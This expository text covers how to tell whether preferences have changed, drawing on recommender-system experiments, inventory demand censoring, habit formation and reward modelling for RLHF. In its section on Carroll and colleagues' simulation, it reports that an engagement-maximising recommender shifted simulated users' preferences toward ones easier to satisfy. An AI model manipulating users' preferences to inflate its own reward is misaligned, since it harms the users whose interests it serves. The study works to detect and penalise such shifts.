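A temporary change can accidentally break a loop of this kind. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's attempt to get its users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a randomly chosen group of users, the platform boosted the ranking of clips in which celebrities urged viewers to get some rest.

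Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed those users any, so it received few signals that could correct the mistake. They call this feedback self-censoring. The campaign produced the missing signals, and the recommender kept showing more celebrity content after the campaign ended.

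Alternatively, the campaign may have given some users a new taste for celebrity videos. Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the extra viewing, and changes in what the recommender showed afterwards support the view that it learned something. But the recommender would learn in the same way from an old taste it had missed and from a new one the campaign had created. To tell these apart, the platform would have needed to ask users about celebrity videos before the campaign started.

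### Predicting how a recommender will change its users

If recommenders can change users' preferences, a company would like to know how a new recommender will affect them before releasing it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to predict this from past logs. The logs must record what each user saw as well as what they chose.

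They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item as a list x, so that the item's value to the user is the product uₜ·x. Their method then has three steps:

1. Train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from everything the user has seen and chosen so far. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the network's estimates go through a logit choice rule, and training rewards it for predicting the user's actual choices.
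2. Let the new recommender produce a list for the user, and use the estimated preferences to simulate a choice from it.
3. Add the simulated list and choice to the user's history, estimate the preferences again, and repeat.

Repeating this process many times gives a forecast of how the new recommender would change its users' preferences. The forecast is more trustworthy if the logs come from a variety of past recommenders, because the network has then been trained on people's responses to different kinds of lists.

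People's tastes also change on their own, so the next problem is deciding which changes are cause for concern. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, under which every change is suspect. The second is the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. They value the items the user chose twice, once by the user's actual preferences at the time and once by the baseline preferences. The difference measures how far the recommender has moved the user.

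Suppose a user at first values a jazz track at 1. After a month in which the service recommends almost nothing but jazz, she values one at 3. If the recommendations had been random, she would value one at 1.5. Ten jazz tracks are worth 30 by her present taste, 10 by her initial taste and 15 by the taste she would have had under random recommendations. A service that measures only present enjoyment would value them at 30, which gives it reason to keep recommending jazz.

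Carroll and colleagues tested all this on simulated users. One recommender tried to maximise engagement with the next item only. Another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole sequence, and a third did the same but also got credit for items that users would have valued under the two baselines. These are the average total values of the items that users chose:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
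|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole sequence, with baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender did best by users' current preferences because it shifted those preferences toward ones that were easy to satisfy. The users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Adding the baselines prevented most of this but reduced engagement by almost a third. The recommender that looked only one item ahead also shifted its users' preferences, though less, so avoiding long-term planning does not fully prevent such shifts.

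For these figures, the researchers gave the recommenders and the evaluation access to the simulated users' real preferences. When they used the trained network instead, it ranked the recommenders in the same order but overestimated the worst one. It estimated the value of its items by initial preferences at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08.

The simulation shows that the method can work, but not that real recommenders manipulate their users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulated users to be manipulable. They adapted an economic theory in which people partly choose convenient preferences, and made choices more predictable in two regions of taste so that a recommender could gain by moving users there. They say nobody has yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

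The method also needs a known rule linking preferences to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of assumption cannot be inferred from observation. The network still did well when Carroll and colleagues gave it a somewhat wrong rule, but this tested only one of many possible errors.

Neither baseline is neutral. A recommender that sticks to users' initial preferences would act against their developing new interests. Random recommendations also influence people, and in the simulation they pushed users' preferences in the opposite direction from the engagement-seeking recommenders. What an AI system should aim for when it can influence preferences is a separate question, which matters for training assistants.

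### Experiments with people

To find out whether recommenders change real people's preferences, researchers need to measure those preferences outside the recommender's own log. Two recent experiments, both about politics, did so with surveys.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with 8,883 people on a website built to look like YouTube. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, and a week later watched up to five videos on the same issue. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four agreed with the video they had just seen and two disagreed, while for the others three agreed and one disagreed. Everyone then answered the policy questions again.

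The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points, and among liberals it rose by 6. If people had picked at random, the change in what was on offer would have shifted these shares by about 12 points. In a viewing log, conservatives would therefore seem to be losing interest in liberal videos, even though the drop is no larger than the change in supply would produce.

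Attitudes hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study, and most of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The surveys were sensitive enough to detect other influences, such as the effect of the first video assigned to moderates. The fourth experiment, in which people watched fixed sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, found no substantial effects either.

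The average session lasted 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on small groups of vulnerable people.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on a real platform. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed, with the latest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

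About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment. Among them, switching to the algorithmic feed moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Some questions in the index concern beliefs about events, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. But in one part, people ranked policy areas by importance, which is close to a preference in the strict sense, and that part moved by 0.11. Party loyalty and affective polarization, meaning hostility towards the other party, did not change.

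Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes. The index differed by only 0.02 standard deviations between people who left the algorithmic feed and people who stayed on it. The likely reason is that users who tried the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose accounts would remain in their chronological feeds after they switched back. Gauthier and colleagues think this may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

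The result on X suggests that an algorithm may have changed people even if removing it does not change them back, because its influence may continue by another route. However, the comparison between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is less reliable than either result alone. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured.

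The two experiments do not contradict each other, since one tested a single viewing session and the other seven weeks of ordinary use. The feed's content also matters. Gauthier and colleagues mention another experiment on X, in which moving posts that expressed partisan animosity up or down in the feed did change hostility between parties. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert urges caution about the size of that effect, because the researchers measured it over a short period at the height of the 2024 American election. These experiments did not test tastes in music, films or food, which may be easier or harder to shift than political views.

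### When people stop wanting what they cannot have

Supply can also change preferences without showing people anything new. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story as his model of "adaptive preferences" in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox stops wanting the grapes because they are out of reach, and it neither chooses nor notices the change. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning by experience, as when someone tastes the grapes and finds them sour.

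The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty and oppression. People who have been deprived for a long time may stop wishing for things they have no hope of getting and learn to take pleasure in small comforts. If we judge their lives only by whether they get what they want, we may conclude that they are doing well. Sen therefore argued against measuring well-being by satisfied desires.

Limits do not always have this effect. Elster also described the reverse, in which people want something more because they cannot have it.

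An adaptive preference is a real change in how someone ranks the options, caused by limited supply. "The shop had run out" and "customers no longer want it" can therefore both be true. Suppose the grocer has put out 2 kg of cherries a day for a year. His regular customers have got used to going without, and they now want 4 kg on only one day in five and 2 kg on the others. Average demand has dropped from 3 kg to 2.4 kg, but he still sells 2 kg every day, so the change doesn't appear in his sales.

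If he goes back to 4 kg, average sales will rise to 2.4 kg. The 0.4 kg he regains was hidden demand, and the 0.6 kg still missing from the original 3 kg is a real loss of interest that his own ordering caused. Someone who looked only at the empty shelves would have attributed the whole shortfall to low stock and expected all of it to return.

Even in this test, sales may climb back to 3 kg only over the following months, either because people rediscover their taste for cherries or because they gradually notice that the shop has them again. Elster thought that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the limits disappear, whereas preferences that come from experience tend to last. A slow recovery may therefore reflect a real change in preference that is now reversing. To check whether customers simply hadn't noticed the cherries, the grocer could tell his regulars that there are plenty and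 see whether they buy them straight away.

Adaptive preferences also make it harder to use initial preferences as a baseline, as Carroll and colleagues' method does. A user who joins a music service after growing up with one radio station has initial preferences that already reflect what the station played. If the service introduces her to folk and she comes to love it, the method will count this as a departure from her initial taste, even though she may have formed that taste because she had little else to choose from.

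## Testing whether preferences changed

A shopkeeper who suspects that customers like a product less than they used to should start with the easiest test and compare two periods only over the range of demand that his records cover in both. If a difference remains, he can offer the same people the same options at both dates, repeating the offer often enough to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary inconsistency. If two explanations still fit, he has to change something himself and observe the result.

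### Comparing the range that both periods show

Suppose the baker puts out four walnut loaves a day in spring and two in autumn. His spring records show whether demand was zero, one, two, three or at least four. His autumn records show only whether it was zero, one or at least two. If nobody wanted a loaf on 25% of days in spring and 40% in autumn, and there are enough days to rule out chance, demand has fallen, and the smaller stock cannot explain the difference. If the shares of days with demand of zero and of one are the same in both seasons, he has no sign that demand for the first two loaves changed, and he cannot tell whether demand for the third and fourth did.

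*Learning When to Restart* turns this comparison into an automatic procedure for a shop that does not know when demand will change, or how often. Each day, the procedure compares a long window, which runs from the last restart to yesterday, with a recent window that ends today. It tries every possible starting day for the recent window. Write G(y) for the share of days in a window on which demand was y or less. The procedure throws away its data and starts again if, for some y no higher than today's stock,

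|G_long(y) − G_recent(y)| > 2√(L/n) + 2√(L/m), where L = ln(2T²/δ)

Here n and m are the numbers of days in the long and recent windows, T is the number of days the shop plans for, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

The threshold is very high: with T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, L is about 17.5, and two windows of 400 days would need a gap of about 0.84. For example, the share of days without customers would have to rise from 5% to 90%. A standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two sets of data, needs a gap of only about 0.10 between two separate windows of that size. But that test covers one comparison at a date chosen in advance, while the procedure must limit false alarms across every window on every day.

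In practice, changes are even harder to detect because the long window contains the recent one, which reduces the difference between them. Suppose demand changes completely after 740 days and the procedure checks 260 days later. The gap can then be at most 0.74, but the threshold is 0.78. No other change date brings the gap closer to the threshold, so this comparison could never trigger a restart within 1,000 days. The constants are chosen for the mathematical proof. A baker who wanted to detect changes would use smaller ones and accept more false alarms.

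The procedure also chooses how much to stock. It starts at the highest level demand could reach and drops a level once demand has been at or below it on clearly more than a share ρ of days, where ρ is the newsvendor's b/(b + h). It then stocks the highest remaining level, so demand at all the lower levels stays visible. After a restart it returns to the maximum, so the whole range can be observed again. The margins are again so wide that, if ρ is 0.75, a baker following the rule exactly would still be stocking the maximum after 1,000 days.

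With whole loaves, the baker also has to record on each sold-out day whether he turned anyone away.

### Why a good order does not need the whole picture

*Learning When to Restart* measures success by regret, the extra cost compared with ordering the best amount for each day's demand distribution. If demand changes S times in T days, regret grows roughly in proportion to √(ST). The paper proves that no method can do substantially better, even one that sees all demand. This is surprising, because the procedure cannot see changes above its stock level. The explanation lies in the cost of a single day:

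cost = h × stock − (h + b) × sales + b × demand

Unseen demand appears only in the last term, which is the same whatever the baker stocked, so that term cancels when he compares two stock levels. He can tell which would have cost less from sales at the higher level alone. If demand rises enough to make a larger order worthwhile, the shop will also sell out more often, which he can see.

Low regret is no evidence that demand stayed the same. Suppose a missed sale costs a baker three times as much as a leftover loaf, so that the best order for walnut loaves is three. Demand on the busiest 15% of days then rises from four loaves to 40, while demand on other days stays the same. Mean demand rises from 1.70 to 7.10 loaves a day, but the best order is still three. A baker who orders three has zero regret before and after the change, and sales stay the same.

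The paper's two case studies, on emergency department visits in New York and COVID-19 tests in the United States, used the version of the procedure for fully visible demand. In both studies, this version had the lowest total cost of six methods.

The guarantee assumes that demand on different days is independent and that changes are limited in number or size. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (Lugosi, Markakis and Neu, 2017) drops both assumptions. It allows any sequence of demand up to a known maximum, provided demand does not react to the shop's orders. But it compares the shop's total cost with a weaker benchmark, the total cost of keeping the single stock level that would have been best in hindsight.

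Their policy picks each day's stock at random. The probability of choosing a stock level is mainly proportional to exp(−η × its estimated cost so far), where η sets how quickly the policy reacts. Sales from a stock of five also show what a stock of three would have sold, so the policy uses each day's sales to update the estimates for every level up to the one in stock. It divides each level's update by the probability of stocking at least that level, as inverse propensity weighting does for items on a screen.

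Earlier theorists had found that a seller facing censored demand should stock extra to learn more, a practice known as "information stalking". Lugosi and colleagues found that this brings almost no benefit by their measure. On average, their policy needs only a fixed number of purely exploratory orders, however long the shop stays open, and censoring raises the guaranteed regret by at most a logarithmic factor.

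They also compare the policy with a benchmark that may switch levels a limited number of times, which suits demand that shifts abruptly. In one simulation of 100,000 days, average demand fell from 15 to 3 at day 20,000 and recovered at day 50,000. A rival policy that explored on a fixed, sparse schedule used outdated information to place orders throughout the second half. The randomised policy adapted, and a variant designed for shifts adapted faster. When demand was stable, though, the rival had about a tenth of the randomised policy's regret.

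A manager can't tell from any of this whether demand changed. Suppose customers want two loaves a day for 500 days and eight a day for the next 500. The best single level fits at least one period badly, and a policy can match its cost even if nobody notices the change.

### Asking the same question again

A real fall in demand may have nothing to do with preference, because customers may have moved away or found another baker. An analyst can measure preference more directly by offering the same people the same options more than once.

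Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with an imaginary choice between two patients who need the same kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and life years the transplant would add. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts reordered and the patients' positions on the screen shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

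On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when one patient had the advantage on seven of the eight facts, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly divided.

Participants saw both patients and all the facts every time, so a change of answer cannot come from stock, price or exposure. It can come from a new view of who deserves a kidney, but also from tiredness, a skipped line or a near tie between the patients.

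Repeating a pair within a session helps to separate noise from more lasting changes. Suppose a woman leans towards Patient A and has a 90% chance of picking A each time, regardless of her other answers. Any two of her answers will differ 18% of the time, whether ten minutes or ten days apart. If her leaning reverses between two sessions, so that she has a 10% chance of picking A, answers within a session will still differ 18% of the time, but answers from different sessions will differ 82% of the time. Disagreement within sessions measures noise, and any extra disagreement between sessions points to something more lasting.

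The study's main measure of stability does not distinguish a change in preference from random variation in answers, because it pools all of a person's answers to a pair. Someone who answers A six times and then B four times gets the same score as someone who scatters the four Bs at random.

A second measure is more informative about lasting change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions. Pure noise would lower this agreement equally whether the sessions were close together or far apart. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, though only weakly (a correlation of −0.12). Some participants' answers do seem to have drifted, but they were answering similar questions over at most two weeks, so the drift could reflect practice or boredom.

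The most consistent participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been taking shortcuts because they were tired, or they may have been working out what mattered most to them. An analyst would want to ignore changes caused by fatigue and respect those that came from reflection, but both produce the same answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why someone changed, even when researchers follow the person over time.

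Unstable participants were also harder to predict. For models trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher among people unstable on both measures than among people stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since no model can predict random answers. The timing of the errors is better evidence of change. Among the most unstable participants, a model trained on one session did worse the further ahead it had to predict, in three of four tests.

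Another limit of fixed questions is that people may behave differently in a shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, gave 1,055 supermarket customers 22 decisions about dividing money between two risky accounts. They scored how closely each person's decisions fitted a single ranking, then did the same for that person's purchases of meat and vegetables over two years. The two scores were uncorrelated. A customer who appears consistent in a survey may therefore appear inconsistent when shopping, or the reverse.

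### Habits and lasting differences

Shoppers who bought rye last week are more likely to buy it this week. This could be because buying rye makes people like it, or because some people have always liked rye more than others. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first case true state dependence, meaning that a past event changes what an otherwise identical person does later. He calls the dependence spurious in the second case, where past purchases only reflect differences that already existed.

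He uses urns to explain the problem. Each person draws a ball on each occasion, and red means that an event, such as buying rye, happens. If everyone has the same urn and puts the ball back, past draws don't help predict later ones. If people have different urns that never change, a red draw suggests an urn with many red balls, so past draws help predict later ones without affecting them. If drawing red adds red balls to the urn, past draws do affect later ones. If someone keeps swapping a few balls at random, regardless of the draws, past draws help predict the near future but become less useful over time. For a shopper, these swaps could represent new jobs, new babies or tastes that drift for reasons unconnected with past purchases.

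Suppose half of customers buy rye on 80% of visits and the other half on 20%. Overall, a customer who bought rye last time buys it again 68% of the time, and one who skipped it buys it 32% of the time. Now suppose instead that all customers are alike and start at 50%, but buying rye raises the next probability to 68% and skipping it lowers the next probability to 32%. Two visits per customer look exactly the same in both cases. A third visit separates them:

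| Three visits | Lasting differences | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, buy, buy | 26.0% | 23.1% |
| Buy, buy, skip | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Buy, skip, buy | 8.0% | 5.1% |

The order of a customer's purchases matters with this kind of habit, whereas only their number matters with lasting differences. An analyst therefore needs each customer's history rather than totals for the whole shop.

Even complete purchase histories may not show whether customers form habits or have lasting differences in preference. Suppose each customer's choices follow draws from an urn that starts with one red ball (buy) and one black ball (skip). Each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour, so each purchase makes the next more likely. "Buy, buy, skip" then has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and "buy, skip, buy" has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Customers without habits, whose fixed probabilities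 of buying are spread evenly from 0 to 1, would produce these and all longer sequences with the same frequencies, so no amount of purchase data could distinguish the two cases.

Heckman applied his distinction to married women's employment, using an American survey that followed the same families for seven years. Among women aged 45 to 59 at the start, having worked before raised the chance of working later, but methods that poorly accounted for lasting differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect. Among women aged 30 to 44, the effect was weak. The unmeasured influences on their decisions faded over time, as in the urn with random swaps.

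True state dependence can also occur without a change in preference, because Heckman's definition covers past events that alter preferences, prices or constraints. A woman who has worked may be offered a higher wage, and a customer who has bought nine loaves may have a card that makes the tenth free. Both would choose differently because of their past, even if their preferences stayed the same.

### Taking an option away and putting it back

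A shortage can help distinguish habit from lasting differences in preference, because it makes people buy something they would not otherwise have chosen. If buying a brand creates loyalty to it, some of these buyers should stay with the new brand when the old one returns. A column on VoxEU describes the ideal experiment, in which complete conversion to the new brand would mean that loyalty came from habit alone.

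*Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* (Levine and Seiler, 2022) studies bottled water purchases around hurricanes. People stock up before a storm, shops run short, and some households have to buy an unfamiliar brand. The main analysis covers 2,201 households that bought water around the time of one of 14 hurricanes.

Levine and Seiler used simulations to show how a shortage could distinguish habit from strong fixed tastes. They created two populations that repeated their previous brand equally often, one because of strong fixed tastes and the other because of weaker tastes combined with habit. They then made products unavailable to a quarter of the shoppers for two weeks and compared each shopper's first purchase after the shortage with the last one before it. Purchases returned to normal at once in the population with strong fixed tastes, but took several weeks to do so in the population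 with habits.

Before the disruption, about 20% of the brands that a real household bought were ones it had not bought in an earlier six-month period. That share rose to about 30% during the two disrupted weeks, then immediately fell back. The result was precise enough to rule out the effect that a conventional model found in the same product category. That model relied on price changes, and Levine and Seiler suspect that discounts tend to coincide with advertising or better shelf positions, which can also influence later purchases.

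They did not observe the empty shelves directly, but inferred the shortages from the surge in sales and the brand switching that followed. The test also covers only a brief interruption, usually a single purchase, of a product whose brands are much alike. They contrast this with work by Figueroa and colleagues (2021) on an earthquake in Chile that kept two leading beers out of shops for several weeks. Those beers afterwards had lost market share to smaller brands, which Figueroa and colleagues interpret as a change in how much people valued the brands.

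The same test can help with any fall in sales that began when an option disappeared. If sales recover as soon as the option returns, its absence was probably the main cause. But people may have stopped wanting it while it was gone and started wanting it again when they saw it.

A partial return is harder to interpret. Suppose a chain sells 20 rye loaves a day in each shop, drops rye for a year, then brings it back and sells 12. Several things could explain the missing eight:

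- Customers came to want rye less while it was gone, as the grocer's customers did with cherries.
- They tried sourdough because there was no rye, and found that they prefer it.
- They now buy rye elsewhere, or do not know that it is back.
- Tastes moved away from rye everywhere, for reasons unconnected with the chain.

In the first two cases, the shortage caused a real change in preference that restoring the option may never reverse. People keep what they have learned about sourdough, and they may also keep a diet or routine they built around it. Similarly, people who switched off X's algorithmic feed probably kept following accounts they had found through it.

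Shops that never dropped rye make a useful comparison. If they still sell 20 loaves, the year without rye caused the loss, though customers may have lost their taste for rye, not know it is back, or now buy it elsewhere. If they also sell 12, something else reduced demand everywhere. The comparison works best if the chain chose at random which shops would drop rye, since it may otherwise have dropped it where interest was already fading.

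### Choosing an intervention

An experiment is worth running only if the remaining explanations call for different actions. If the baker should bake fewer loaves whether his customers have moved away or now like bread less, he can skip the test. As Hssaine and Sinclair showed, he also needs to measure demand above his highest past stock level only if the best order might be above that level.

**Overstocking** reveals that hidden demand directly. At least four people want a walnut loaf on 15% of days, so the baker would need to put out extra stock on about 133 days to see 20 such days. If he puts out eight loaves instead of four and each leftover costs £1, the unsold extra loaves will cost him roughly £450 to £530, minus whatever he gains from the additional sales. He should pick the days at random, as in the simulated stock audit. He will learn only about present demand, and only up to eight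 loaves. A fuller shelf may also attract attention and create some of the demand he is trying to measure.

**Logging unmet requests** is cheaper. Just recording each day whether anyone asked for a loaf after the last one sold would settle whether demand was exactly four or more than four. Lugosi and colleagues found that one well-known ordering method can perform badly without this information, even when demand never changes. They also cite a study by Besbes and colleagues in which censoring cost sellers about ten times as much as failing to plan ahead, which suggests that measuring lost sales is worth the effort. But many customers who see an empty shelf leave without asking, and one customer may ask three times. If people become more willing to ask, the log will show a rise in demand that did not happen.

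**Random exposure** serves the same purpose for recommender systems. The service has to show random items both before and after the suspected change, because a later sample alone has no baseline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a user group's click rate from 50% to 40%, it would need about 390 random displays in each period. One drawback is that users see many items they do not want. Displaying an item also does not guarantee that anyone looked at it, and repeated exposure to new things may itself change people's tastes.

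**Asking people directly** can uncover reasons that their choices do not show. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to rank the facts they had used and describe their strategy, and they recommend collecting more evidence of this kind. A question such as "If rye and white were both on the shelf at today's prices, which would you take?" keeps the options fixed, whereas people may answer "Do you still like rye?" with their general feelings. A shop that asks both before and after a shortage does not have to rely on customers' memories. But people may not know why they changed, or that they changed at all, and they can say they would buy rye without having to buy it.

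| What is still unclear | What to do | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop sold out in both periods, so demand above the stock level may have changed | Overstock on randomly chosen days | Leftover goods | Past demand, and demand above the new stock level |
| The shop sold out but cannot get more stock | Log unmet requests | Staff time | People who leave without asking |
| Clicks fell while the system was also showing different items | Show random items in both periods | Less relevant recommendations | Items on the screen that nobody looked at |
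| Answers changed although the options stayed the same | Repeat questions within and between sessions | Participants' time | The reason for a lasting change |
| Past buyers keep buying, through habit or lasting taste | Observe them after a brief shortage | Lost sales, if the shop creates the shortage | Habits that take longer to form |
| Sales fell after an option disappeared | Restore it in randomly chosen places | Shelf space and stock | Whether a partial return reflects changed tastes or lack of awareness |
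| The same behaviour fits several reasons | Ask people, before and after if possible | Survey time | Reasons that people do not know or will not admit |

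## Preference data for training AI assistants

To learn which answers people like, developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT often show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that turns a prompt and an answer into a score. They then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

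The link between choices and scores is the logit rule again, with a choice set of two. If r is the score, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If 73% of raters prefer A, the two scores should differ by 1. Developers fit the scores to the recorded choices by minimising the sum of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, points out that this is logistic regression on differences in score, and warns against reading a single score as an absolute measure of worth.

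When a rater compares two answers, both are on the screen and neither can sell out, so the comparison avoids some of the problems of a shop's sales records. But the rater did not choose which two answers to compare, and may not know enough to judge them.

### What "A beats B" leaves open

Suppose a user asks how long to bake a large rye loaf, and the right answer is 50 minutes. Answer A gives 30 minutes and answer B gives 10. Most raters choose A, although either time would leave the loaf raw in the middle.

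Scores of 8 for A and 7 for B fit these choices, and so do −7 and −8. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that the predictions stay the same if both scores change by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The choices also don't show how A ranks against an answer that nobody generated. An answer C that says 50 minutes could belong above A, between A and B, or below both. The reward model will still give C a score, based on how C resembles answers to other prompts.

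Letting raters reject both answers is one way to supply the missing absolute level. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) builds a reward model with this outside option, which is equivalent to a shopper buying nothing. The model fixes the score of "neither" at zero, so an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its share of choices to the share for "neither".

| Prompt | Choose A | Choose B | Choose neither | Score of A | Score of B |
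|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rye loaf | 20% | 10% | 70% | −1.25 | −1.95 |
| Another question | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.79 | 1.10 |

Without the third button, the data for both prompts would look identical, with A winning two-thirds of the time. With the button, a negative score means that raters would prefer no answer to this one. But the zero point can move. If people get used to better assistants and reject more answers, the same answer will score lower than before, even if nobody has changed how they rank the answers.

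Pairs of bad answers are also poor training material. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs with similar gaps in quality, such as scores of 9 and 7 or scores of 3 and 1. Models trained on pairs whose better answer scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better across a set of benchmarks than models trained on pairs whose better answer scored 6 or less. *AIR* attributes this to choices between two poor answers being noisier. The high-scoring pairs may also have helped by giving the model a good answer to learn from.

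Answers collected from several different models may not include a good or distinctive one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that candidate answers from different models were so alike that popular training methods struggled to learn how people's preferences differ, even along two of the main dimensions on which values vary around the world. If every candidate takes the same stance, raters who disagree about that stance cannot show it through their choices. The paper proposes negatively correlated sampling, in which including one answer makes similar answers less likely to be included, and uses it to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment.

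### When users write the prompts they judge

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask when a set of comparisons would show what people would choose between answers they never saw. They treat the prompt and its two answers as a medical treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. Three assumptions are together sufficient:

- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the rater really would make between those two answers.
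- **Unconfoundedness:** which prompt and answers a rater gets is unrelated to what that rater would prefer.
- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Positivity cannot hold for language in practice because there are too many possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two weaker assumptions. A limited list of features, such as accuracy, length and tone, must capture everything about a text that affects its reward, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing. Researchers can then estimate a new answer's reward from old answers with the same features.

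Some combinations of features are rare. Complete answers are seldom short, and answers about work are seldom informal. To find out how much this matters, the researchers took answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each answer for truthfulness and for following instructions. They set the true reward at one quarter truthfulness and three quarters following instructions, and used this formula to generate choices between answers. They then trained reward models on 15,000 pairs at a time, varying how closely the two features were correlated.

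| Correlation between the features in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on pairs where the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column hardly changes, so a developer who tests the model on more data of the same kind will not notice the problem. The last column covers pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. Only these pairs show how a rater trades one feature off against the other. If the features follow a bell curve, such pairs make up half the data when the correlation between the features is 0 but only a seventh when it is 0.9. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63. Correlation explains only part of the gap between the columns. Conflicting pairs were harder to predict even with no correlation, probably because the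 two answers are closer in value.

Unconfoundedness fails when people judge answers to their own prompts, as users of a public assistant do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions and also prefer more technical answers. Suppose experts are 20% of users and prefer the technical answer 90% of the time, while other users prefer it 30% of the time. If experts write 80% of the specialised questions, the technical answer wins 78% of comparisons on those questions. If the same questions were assigned to users at random, it would win 42%.

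The 78% figure is right for the people who ask specialised questions today. But if the assistant becomes popular with patients and the experts' share of these questions drops to 20%, the technical answer will win only 42% of the time. An analyst might then report that users have come to like technical answers less, even though no user's preferences have changed.

In their second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The helpfulness raters saw mostly requests for help, and the harmlessness raters saw prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Earlier researchers had added artificial labels showing how each group would judge the other group's prompts. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often a rater's aim matched the type of prompt, from half the time (no confounding)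 to always.

One study compared a basic reward model, which takes the rater's aim as an extra input, with an adversarial one. In the adversarial model, one part of the network predicts the rater's aim from an internal representation of the text, and training adjusts the representation to make that prediction fail. This is meant to remove information about the type of prompt while keeping what matters to the rater.

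| How often aim and prompt matched in training | Basic model, matching pairs | Adversarial model, matching pairs | Basic model, mismatched pairs | Adversarial model, mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 68.4% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

Accuracy on matching pairs rose as the confounding got worse, just as the grocer's forecasts improved while he was losing sales. When aim and prompt always matched, the better design did not help on mismatched pairs, where guessing would have scored 50%. When one example in ten was mismatched, it scored three points higher than the basic model. Including a few mismatched examples therefore helped more than improving the model without them.

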